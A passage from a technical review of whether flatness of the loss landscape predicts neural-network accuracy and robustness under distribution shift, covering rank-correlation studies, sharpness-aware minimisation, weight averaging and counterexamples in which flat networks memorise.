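Sharpness and error have different units, so most of these studies compare rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, looks at every pair of models. A pair agrees if the sharper model also has the higher error, and disagrees if the sharper model has the lower error. With $M$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

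A $\tau$ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. At 0.4, the rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs of models. In small collections, $\tau$ can differ noticeably from zero by chance. For 50 models with no real relationship between sharpness and error, it will fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with error from the weak hypothesis that the flattest models do well, regardless of how error varies among the sharper ones.

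The rank correlation between sharpness and error, Kendall's $\tau$, does not determine whether the flattest model is the most accurate. Suppose five models, listed from flattest to sharpest, have errors of 20%, 30%, 28%, 24% and 22%. The flattest model is the best, but $\tau$ is −0.2. Now suppose the flattest of ten models has the highest error, and error rises with sharpness among the other nine. Then $\tau$ is 0.6, even though the flattest model is the worst.

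### Early evidence from small image networks

Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches were sharper and less accurate than those trained with small batches. They also tried training with small batches first, then switching to large ones. When the small-batch stage lasted only a few epochs (passes through the data), the final network was still sharp and no more accurate than one trained only with large batches.

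In these experiments batch size affected both sharpness and error, but it also changed the number of updates. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 10 updates with batches of a tenth of the data, but about 195 with batches of 256. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a 2021 survey, reports that later experiments traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number.

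In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, researchers at Google varied seven hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Combining three values of each gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repeats brought the total to over 10,000. The researchers trained every network to about the same training loss and ranked the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error.

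A single hyperparameter can produce a respectable $\tau$. The researchers calculated that a measure which recorded only a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differed in one hyperparameter, and averaged the results. The figure of 0.398 given earlier for worst-case sharpness combined with weight norm is such an average. A version that scales each perturbation to the size of the weight did better:

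| Hyperparameter that varies | Worst-case sharpness with weight norm | Version scaled to weight size | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

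The last column ranks the networks using only conventional wisdom about each hyperparameter, for example that larger learning rates generalise better. Its average is a simple mean of the seven values. The scaled version is impressive in that a single formula nearly matches seven separate rules. It also scores slightly higher than the 0.49 that the true generalisation gap would score with random noise of two percentage points added. But for most hyperparameters, it predicts little that a practitioner would not have guessed from the training settings.

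In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued for judging each measure by its worst case instead of its average error across comparisons. A measure that is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but a theory of generalisation ought to explain the tenth case too.

To do so, they took two hyperparameter settings that differ in one value and trained ten networks at each, which gives 100 pairs. They counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. They repeated this for many comparisons on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and left out those in which the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons that varied width.

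Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong for every pair in at least one comparison. For instance, one flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory worked well when depth rose from 3 to 4 layers but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of that measure's failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. The flatness measures still did well on average, as they had in the Google study.

The worst-case standard is strict, and failing it somewhere among so many comparisons is unsurprising. It suits a theory better than a practical tool, since someone choosing between models may accept a measure that is usually right. But they can rely on the measure only if their choice resembles the comparisons in which it succeeds. These studies used small image networks and test data from the training distribution, so they don't establish that the measure would be reliable for other models or for shifted data.

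### ImageNet models and shifted images

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness on the training images, with and without normalised logits. They compared it with error on ordinary ImageNet test images and on three shifted datasets: ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of the same kinds of object), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong).

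One collection had 56 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The models had the same architecture but differed in data augmentation, weight decay, learning rate, and whether training randomly switched off parts of the network. Their errors on ordinary test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, which is plenty of variation for testing whether sharpness predicts error. A second collection had 54 similar models that were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset.

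The third collection contained CLIP, a model trained on a dataset of images and text much larger than ImageNet, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The table gives $\tau$ at the radius of 0.002, and a positive value means that flatter models made fewer errors.

| Models | Logits | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
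| 56 transformers, ImageNet only | Raw | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| 56 transformers, ImageNet only | Normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 54 transformers, ImageNet-21k first | Raw | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 54 transformers, ImageNet-21k first | Normalised | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| 72 CLIP models | Raw | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| 72 CLIP models | Normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |

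Sharpness with normalised logits divided the 56 transformers into two clear clusters, according to whether parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The clusters did not differ consistently in error. Within each cluster, models with stronger weight decay usually did better on the shifted images, but sharpness did not reflect this difference either.

The CLIP results are the hardest to reconcile with the flatness hypothesis, because sharpness doesn't seem to hurt accuracy on ordinary test images and seems to be a misleading predictor of accuracy on shifted ones. On ImageNet-A with raw logits, the flatter model of a pair had the higher error 79% of the time.

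The one favourable result was for the 56 transformers, where average-case sharpness with normalised logits correlated positively with error on all the test sets (0.29 to 0.46). Flatness predicted accuracy fairly well for these models, although some flat ones still had high errors on the shifted images. But the same measure had a weakly negative correlation with error for the 54 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the result did not hold even for other models of the same architecture.

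The correlation also depends on the perturbation radius. For the CLIP models on ImageNet-R, average-case sharpness with normalised logits gave a correlation of −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 and 0.26 at a radius of 0.004. Cheng and colleagues often found larger perturbations more informative for ordinary test data. However, in a later experiment with ResNets, a common type of convolutional image network, the correlation on corrupted images moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.07 to −0.62 as the radius grew. Nobody could have known which radius to trust without already knowing the errors on the shifted data.

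### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

In their language experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 versions of BERT, an early transformer language model. Other researchers had fine-tuned them on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

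The models all did about equally well on new MNLI pairs, but they differed on HANS, a test set built to expose shallow strategies. One such strategy is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This strategy fails on "The lawyer whom the judge thanked left" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On HANS pairs of this word-overlap type, the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

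This is a real example of the problem in the earlier two-feature counterexample, where models fit the training data equally well but rely on different features. Worst-case sharpness did not distinguish the models. In the main comparison, its correlation with error was at most 0.04 on MNLI and on each of three HANS categories. The HANS correlations were all slightly negative, and most were small enough to be due to chance.

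Average-case sharpness correlated more strongly with error. On the word-overlap pairs, the correlation was negative in every version tested and reached −0.58, so flatter models tended to rely more on the shallow strategy. On another HANS category, it was positive, at up to 0.24. Because the sign changed between categories of the same test set, a user could not rely on it.

### Comparisons within and across training recipes

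The earlier successes came from convolutional networks, small datasets and models with almost no training error, and any of these might explain the difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore returned to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. The training recipes varied in learning rate, data augmentation, the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation, and whether they used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

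Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter models had clearly lower test error. Across all recipes, the correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. A made-up example shows how pooling recipes can make the correlation negative. Suppose three models trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 6%, 7% and 8%, and three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. The rankings by sharpness and error match perfectly within each recipe, but the rank correlation $\tau$ over all six models is −0.2, because augmentation raised sharpness and lowered error.

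Similar results may be common. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* finds that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima, which can coincide with better accuracy, calibration and robustness. This fits the paper's argument that a sharp minimum may reflect a more complex function.

For the vision transformers, sharpness did not predict test error even among models trained with the same recipe. Some models had the same test error although one was ten times as sharp as another. Returning to a small dataset and near-zero training error was therefore not enough to restore the relationship between sharpness and test error.

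The shifted test set was CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness, each at several radii. On the corrupted images, $\tau$ ranged from −0.62 to 0.24 for the ResNets, and 47 of the 48 values were negative for the transformers. Neither the strong nor the weak hypothesis held for either architecture.

### The learning rate as a common cause

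Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did correlate consistently with the learning rate. Because curvature limits the step size, a larger learning rate tends to produce a flatter solution. They confirmed this for adaptive sharpness too, especially among models with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

Whether flatter models are more accurate depends on how the learning rate affects accuracy. When a network trains from scratch, a large learning rate often helps it generalise, so the flatter models also generalise better. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can overwrite useful features the model already has. CLIP's original features work well on unusual images because CLIP learned them from so much data, and the models fine-tuned with small learning rates kept more of them. Those models were sharper and more accurate on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

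This also changes how to interpret the earlier evidence. The benefit of a large learning rate is closely tied to the amount of random noise in training, which also depends on the batch size, the momentum and, in many networks, the weight decay. A study that varies all of these settings may seem to confirm the value of flatness several times when it has mostly measured the same effect repeatedly.

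Differences in learning rate cannot explain every failure. The BERT models were all trained with the same learning rate, and worst-case sharpness still did not predict their errors. A more likely explanation in their case is that the training data do not show which strategy will still work under the shift.

### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a further explanation using diagonal linear networks, the regression models with effective weights $\beta_i = u_i v_i$ described earlier. These models are simple enough to solve by hand.

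Take half the summed squared error as the loss, and scale each feature so that its squared values over the training set add up to 1. Where the training loss is zero, the part of the Hessian that belongs to feature $i$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v_i^2 & u_iv_i \\ u_iv_i & u_i^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $u_i^2+v_i^2$ and 0. If the features are also uncorrelated, all the other entries are zero. Ordinary sharpness therefore has the rescaling problem described earlier.

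To remove the problem, let the permitted change in $u_i$ be proportional to $\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$ and the change in $v_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{|v_i|/|u_i|}$. Multiplying the Hessian entries by these factors, as in adaptive sharpness, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} |\beta_i| & \beta_i \\ \beta_i & |\beta_i| \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $2|\beta_i|$ and 0. Average-case sharpness at a small radius depends on the sum of the eigenvalues and worst-case sharpness on the largest one, so

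$$S_{\text{avg}}^{\rho} \approx \rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i| = \rho^2\,\|\beta\|_1, \qquad S_{\max}^{\rho} \approx \rho^2\max_i|\beta_i| = \rho^2\,\|\beta\|_\infty.$$

The L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is small when only a few features have large weights, and the maximum norm is small when the weights are spread evenly. The elementwise scaling described earlier leads to squares of the weights instead. The L1 result assumes only the scaling of the features. The maximum-norm result also assumes that the features are uncorrelated. This is impossible when there are more features than training examples, so the maximum-norm result is an approximation in that case.

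Consider a training set of two examples with three features each. One has features $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and target 1, and the other has features $(0,\,0.87,\,-0.87)$ and target 0. Effective weights of $(1,0,0)$ fit both examples, and so do $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

| Effective weights | Sum of eigenvalues (average case) | Largest eigenvalue (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 3 | 1.5 |

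The sparse solution is flatter under the average-case measure, and the even one is flatter under the worst-case measure. The average-case measure therefore leads to the right model if only one feature matters, and the worst-case measure does if all three matter equally. We can't tell which is true from the two training examples, so we need to know something about the data before choosing a measure of sharpness.

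Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts test loss in 200 diagonal networks with 200 features each, where 90% of the true weights were zero. The L1 norm is the right complexity measure for such a problem. Average-case sharpness with suitable scaling correlated with test loss at about 0.8, but left some differences in test loss unexplained. Nobody knows what the equivalent of the L1 norm would be for a vision transformer trained on photographs.

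Flatness might still predict accuracy under a better measure, even where existing measures fail. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling, and that a meaningful measure of sharpness must account for them. Adaptive sharpness does not account for these additional symmetries, which might explain some of the poor results for transformers. This omission cannot explain the pooled results for ResNets, because adaptive sharpness correctly handles their main rescalings.

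### Sharp minima from larger datasets

More training data usually improves a model, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* examines how it affects flatness. The researchers trained small networks on different amounts of data and compared them on the loss landscape of a small training set. They measured the volume of the basin around each network by recording how far the weights could move in each of 500 random directions before the loss passed a threshold. In $n$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$, where $r$ is that distance.

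Networks trained on 60 handwritten digits reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. On the loss landscape for the 60 digits, the less accurate networks had larger basins. The same pattern held for the other image datasets. A network trained on more data has to satisfy many more constraints, so its weights can presumably change less before the loss rises.

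The volume estimate is crude because the largest distance found dominates the average. With 100,000 weights, a distance only 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{432}$ times as much to the average. However, ranking the digit networks by mean or minimum distance gave the same order, so the result probably does not depend on this flaw.

Among networks trained on the same data, flatter networks were more accurate, as usual. Small batches gave larger basins and better accuracy, while adding mislabelled examples to the training set gave smaller basins and worse accuracy. Flatness therefore seems more useful for choosing between networks trained on the same data than between networks trained on different data. One exception was an arithmetic task that shows grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the training loss has levelled off. On this task, the basin shrank steadily as the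 network learned to generalise.

The paper does not test distribution shift, but the same effect may have contributed to the ImageNet results. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more accurate than those trained on ImageNet alone and had much higher worst-case sharpness. Models trained on broader data often cope best with a shift, so choosing the model that is flattest on a narrow training set could rule them out.

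### Other recent tests

Some studies, including the image experiments by Zou and colleagues described earlier, find that flatter models handle shifted data better. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for systems that detect synthetic voices. Sharpness correlated moderately to strongly with error on five of six sets of recordings from outside the training domain.

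Some of these detectors were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which made them flatter and more accurate on unseen recordings. If that method improves accuracy in some way unrelated to flatness, pooling detectors trained with and without it would still produce a correlation between flatness and accuracy. A correlation within each group would be more convincing. The paper also compares sharpness with error dataset by dataset, which suggests that the researchers measured sharpness on the test recordings. If so, the measure is of little use for predicting accuracy before a shift, because it requires the shifted data.

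Data augmentation raises the same difficulty because it changes both flatness and robustness. Training on altered images could make a model robust to altered images regardless of how that training affects the loss landscape. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that augmentations that densely cover the surroundings of each image lead to broad, flat regions and protect against corruptions and changes of domain. This conflicts with the finding that augmentation often gives sharper minima, perhaps because the two papers use different augmentations or measures.

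Papers on newer measures report higher correlations, but on ordinary test data rather than under distribution shift. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a measure based on Rényi entropy and finds that it tracks the generalisation gap better than earlier measures. The measure has an adjustable setting, and the paper plots the value that gives the highest correlation. Choosing the setting after seeing the results can make a measure look better than it would in use, so the comparison needs repeating with the setting fixed beforehand.

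Sharpness can also lose its predictive value on test data from the same source as the training data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) studies calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error fell with sharpness on the training data, but the link was less consistent on test data. With one optimizer, Muon, the test correlation was negative, because the model became almost perfectly calibrated on the training data but stayed overconfident on new examples.

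### Evidence from larger language models

Papers on larger language models often assume a link between sharpness and robustness to distribution shift instead of testing it. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a fine-tuning run will turn out from a short trial run. One of its inputs is average-case sharpness, chosen because Hessian estimates are unstable and require a lot of compute at this scale. The paper describes flat minima as more robust under distribution shift, but it reports only that the measure separates datasets on which models generalise well from those on which they overfit during the trial. This result is useful for choosing training data but is little evidence of how a finished model will behave on new kinds of input.

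*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise claims better generalisation under shift, based on higher scores after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on a few examples per task. Higher scores from a flatness-seeking method do not show that sharpness would correctly rank finished models by their accuracy under shift. The BERT experiment is a more direct test, and its result was unfavourable, but it covers only one small model and one kind of shift. A stronger test would measure the sharpness of many fine-tuned versions of a current language model before looking at any shifted data, and compare only versions with the same learning rate and training set.

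## What training for flatness does to robustness

Comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effect of whatever produced it, such as the learning rate or the amount of data. A stronger test is to train the same network twice, once normally and once with a method designed to lower sharpness, and then measure how robust each version is. If both runs start from the same weights and use the data in the same order, the training method must have caused any consistent difference between them.

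A method that trains for flatness may also change other things, so flatness may not be the cause of a difference in robustness. Attributing the difference to flatness requires checking that sharpness fell and that the method had no other way of improving robustness.

Training for flatness can also make sharpness a less reliable proxy for robustness, an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, rescaling the layers or scaling up the logits can make a classifier much flatter without changing any of its decisions. Even if flat networks are usually robust, a network that became flat this way may not be.

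### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* proposes minimising the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Finding that point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$, using one batch of examples.
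2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to $w$ and take a downhill step with the gradient from the new point:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Take the loss $\tfrac12hw^2$ with $w$ positive. The gradient is $hw$, so uphill means towards larger $w$, and the uphill move ends at $w+\rho$. The gradient there is

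$$h(w+\rho)=hw+h\rho.$$

Ordinary gradient descent uses the gradient $hw$, and SAM adds $h\rho$ to it. With $\rho=0.05$, the added term is 0.05 where the curvature $h$ is 1 and 5 where it is 100.

This push points towards the minimum of the same parabola, so it does not explain how SAM finds a flatter minimum. The curvature has to vary for that to happen. Let a second weight $v$ control the curvature, with a loss of $\tfrac12(1+v^2)w^2$. Every point with $w=0$ is a minimum, and the flattest is at $v=0$. At $w=0.001$ and $v=3$, the ordinary gradient with respect to $v$ is $vw^2$, or 0.000003, so $v$ hardly moves. SAM computes this gradient at about $w+\rho=0.051$, where it is 0.0078, so $v$ moves gradually towards the flatter minima.

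To first order, the highest nearby loss is $L(w)+\rho\|g\|$, so SAM resembles the gradient regularisation used against reward hacking, which penalises the squared length of the gradient. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites many variants, including some that explicitly penalise the gradient or the curvature and one that uses randomisation to save computation.

SAM lowers error on ordinary test data. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it lowered the error of a wide residual network from 18.8% to 16.5% after 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 3.5% to 2.7%. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the researchers also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and used the better of its two scores. This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't show why SAM helps.

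One detail of the algorithm suggests that the reason may be complicated. The update ignores how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $w$. Including this effect should have given a more accurate gradient for the stated objective, but it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) looks for flat regions without moving uphill. Towards the end of training, it holds the learning rate high so the weights keep moving, saves a copy every few epochs, and averages the copies. Suppose the loss along one direction is low between −1 and 1 and high outside. Copies at −0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 average to 0.1. The average can move at least 0.9 either way before the loss rises, but the copy at 0.9 can move only 0.1 to the right.

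*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted SWA to domain generalisation, where a model trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a kind it has never seen. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and researchers hold out one of these domains for testing. SWA usually averages fewer than ten copies of the weights, which Cha and colleagues considered too few for a network with 23 million weights. SWAD averages the weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss first stops improving and the point where it has clearly begun to rise. Stopping there keeps overfitted weights out of the average.

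Across five benchmarks, SWAD raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 63.3% to 66.9%, with gains ranging from 1.6 percentage points on VLCS to 5.6 on DomainNet. A consistent gain of this size is impressive because an earlier comparison, DomainBed, had found that ordinary training does about as well as specialised methods. SWAD also beat the 65.3% average obtained by picking the best earlier method for each benchmark.

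To check that SWAD had reduced sharpness, Cha and colleagues moved the weights in 100 random directions on PACS. The loss rose less for SWAD than for ordinary training, SWA or SAM. They also considered whether SWAD might be a better training method in general. Mixup and a related method, CutMix, are popular ways of improving accuracy on familiar domains, but they did not help on unseen ones. SWA and SAM helped on both.

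This makes flatness a plausible cause, but averaging weights can help even without it. On the parabola $\tfrac12hw^2$, the curvature is $h$ everywhere. If 100 copies of $w$ scatter independently around the minimum, their average has 1/100 of the expected excess loss of a single copy, though the curvature is the same at both. Weights from successive training steps are far from independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. SWAD also uses the validation loss to choose which weights to average, which could help regardless of flatness. *SelfReg* (2021), another domain-generalisation method, left weight averaging out of its main benchmark comparison to keep it fair.

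The theory behind SWAD does not settle the matter. Its bound on the loss in a new domain adds three terms: the highest training loss within a radius $\gamma$ of the weights, a distance between the domains, and a term for the limited number of examples. Only the first depends on which weights training finds. The last contains the logarithm of

$$N=\left\lceil\left(\frac{\text{diameter of the parameter space}}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\right\rceil,$$

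where $d$ is the number of weights. With 23 million weights, 10,000 images and a diameter only ten times the radius, this part alone contributes about 73 to a bound on a loss that cannot exceed 1.

### Flat networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest solutions generalise. They already knew that sharp networks can generalise well, so they looked for flat ones that generalise badly. They studied new data from the training distribution, not shifted data, but a network that fails on data like its training data is unlikely to be useful on shifted data.

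Each of their examples is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. The answer turned out to depend on small details of the architecture:

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
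| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity across the training examples, and layer normalisation rescales the activity of all the units for each example. The proof for batch normalisation requires a particularly complete training set, though SAM generalised even without such a set.

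To see how a flat network can fail, suppose that it fits every training example exactly. The trace is then

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the output for example $i$. Suppose also that a single hidden unit is active for that example, with activity $z$ and outgoing weight $a$. The correct answer is $+1$ or $-1$, so $|az|=1$, and with a bias

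$$\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2=a^2(d+1)+z^2\ge 2\sqrt{d+1}.$$

The right balance between $a$ and $z$ reaches this minimum. The formula does not depend on what the unit does for inputs outside the training set.

A network can therefore give each training example its own unit, which outputs zero for every other input. The network then fits the training set perfectly and outputs zero everywhere else. With 30 features and 100 training examples, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network uses four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two features, and is right on every input. Both networks have a trace of $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.3, the lowest possible for a network that fits the data.

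Removing the bias prevents this kind of memorisation. For any input $x$, a unit without a bias is active for either $x$ or $-x$ (unless its input is zero), so it responds to about half of all inputs instead of just one. Wen and colleagues prove that every flattest solution then generalises, given enough examples.

Experiments tested these results with 30 features and 100 training examples, using SAM with one example per batch, a version that theory links to a lower Hessian trace. Without a bias, both SAM and ordinary gradient descent with weight decay generalised perfectly. With a bias, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent, but it generalised much worse, and its performance on new data began to decline after 4,000 epochs. This is the Goodhart problem in a very small network, because reducing sharpness, the proxy, made generalisation worse.

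The result for layer normalisation is harder to explain. Memorising solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first-layer weights so that SAM could not lower sharpness simply by enlarging them. Since the trace cannot distinguish this solution from a memorising one, something else about training, still unknown, must have led SAM to it.

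These cases rule out a general theory in which low sharpness alone ensures good generalisation. They do not show how often large networks end up at flat solutions that memorise the training data, because the networks tested were tiny and the training set covered a very small fraction of the possible inputs.

### SAM, weight decay and augmentation on corrupted images

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* tests robustness directly, and in larger networks. For each dataset, its authors trained networks from ten random seeds under six conditions, with the same starting weights and data order for every condition. They measured sharpness at the end of training and accuracy on corrupted images. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where higher values of the last two measures mean sharper minima:

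| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

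The baseline was the flattest network on both measures and had one of the two lowest accuracies on corrupted images. SAM raised that accuracy by 7.7 points but also made the network sharper. A third measure, a form of average-case sharpness, followed the same pattern, except that adding SAM to augmentation lowered it slightly. Weight decay alone increased sharpness without improving accuracy on corrupted images, so sharpness was not sufficient for robustness either.

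Most of SAM's gain seems to come from higher accuracy overall rather than greater stability. Its accuracy on clean images rose by 7.4 points, almost as much as on corrupted ones. The drop from clean to corrupted images was 13.4 points for the baseline and 13.1 with SAM. With random rotations and crops as augmentation, accuracy was higher on both kinds of image, but the drop grew to about 20 points.

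With the smallest uphill step, a radius of 0.0025, SAM lowered all three measures of sharpness below the baseline and raised accuracy on corrupted images to 60.1%. With a radius of 0.25, the Fisher–Rao norm was over 250 times the baseline's, and accuracy on corrupted images rose to 68.5%. SAM therefore improved robustness both when it lowered measured sharpness and when it raised it. At a radius of 0.5, accuracy on corrupted images fell to 52.8%, but the network also classified only about 64% of its training images correctly.

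To support their argument that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function, the authors also trained small networks to separate two rings of points. They moved the rings closer together, which tightens the boundary between the classes. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. This is good evidence that sharpness need not mean memorisation. It does not show that more complex functions made the image networks robust, and the authors say the causal relationship is unresolved.

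Differences in confidence may explain some of the increase in sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues normalised the logits, but none of the three measures here does, so a network that fits its training images very confidently will look flat. The baseline classified all of its training images correctly, while the figures imply 99.0% for augmentation and 97.7% for augmentation with SAM, so those networks probably had a higher training loss. Even small differences can matter, since lowering the margin from 10 to 8.8 in the earlier two-class example triples adaptive sharpness, about as much as SAM raised the Fisher–Rao norm.

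Because the design is matched, we can attribute the gains in robustness to SAM and augmentation, but not to the sharper minima they produced. The sharper minima are evidence against the claim that these methods work by lowering the three measures. A measure that corrected for confidence might still show that SAM finds flatter minima.

The results on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, were less consistent. SAM alone made the network slightly flatter, lowering the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43, and raised accuracy on clean images by 3.4 points. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the network did not become clearly more robust.

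### Noisy weights during training

Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, report the opposite pattern, in which lower sharpness accompanies better accuracy on corrupted images. In variational training, a network learns a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Each training step draws $M$ sets of weights from this distribution and averages their gradients. Variational training usually also penalises the learned distribution's distance from a prior, but Marusic and colleagues omit this penalty.

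The noise limits how sharp a minimum the training can settle in. During ordinary training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise to about the stability limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Now take the parabola $\tfrac12hw^2$ and let the weight have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A step lowers the expected loss, on average, only if

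$$h<\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{M\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\mu^2}{s^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient. If $\gamma$ equals 1, a single sample halves the limit, but 16 samples lower it by only 6%. Fewer samples should therefore lead to flatter minima. Marusic and colleagues prove a similar condition for smooth losses in general, though not for the momentum and small batches used in practice.

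They tested the prediction with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging over five seeds. With one sample, peak sharpness was lower than in ordinary training at every learning rate they tried, but by less than half. Accuracy was similar on clean images and higher on corrupted ones. Increasing the number of samples from 1 to 16 led to sharper minima and lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

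This steady response to the number of samples is better evidence than a single comparison between two methods. But changing $M$ changes the noise as well as the sharpness, and noise could improve robustness directly. Only the input and output layers had noisy weights, and given the weight-input identity described earlier, noise in the input layer may act partly like training on altered images. Such training would help with corrupted images whether or not the minimum was flat.

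The conflict with the function-centric study may also be smaller than it looks. Marusic and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue at its peak during training, whereas the function-centric study used other measures at the end of training. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness falls towards zero late in training as the network becomes more confident, so a network with a lower peak could still have higher sharpness at the end.

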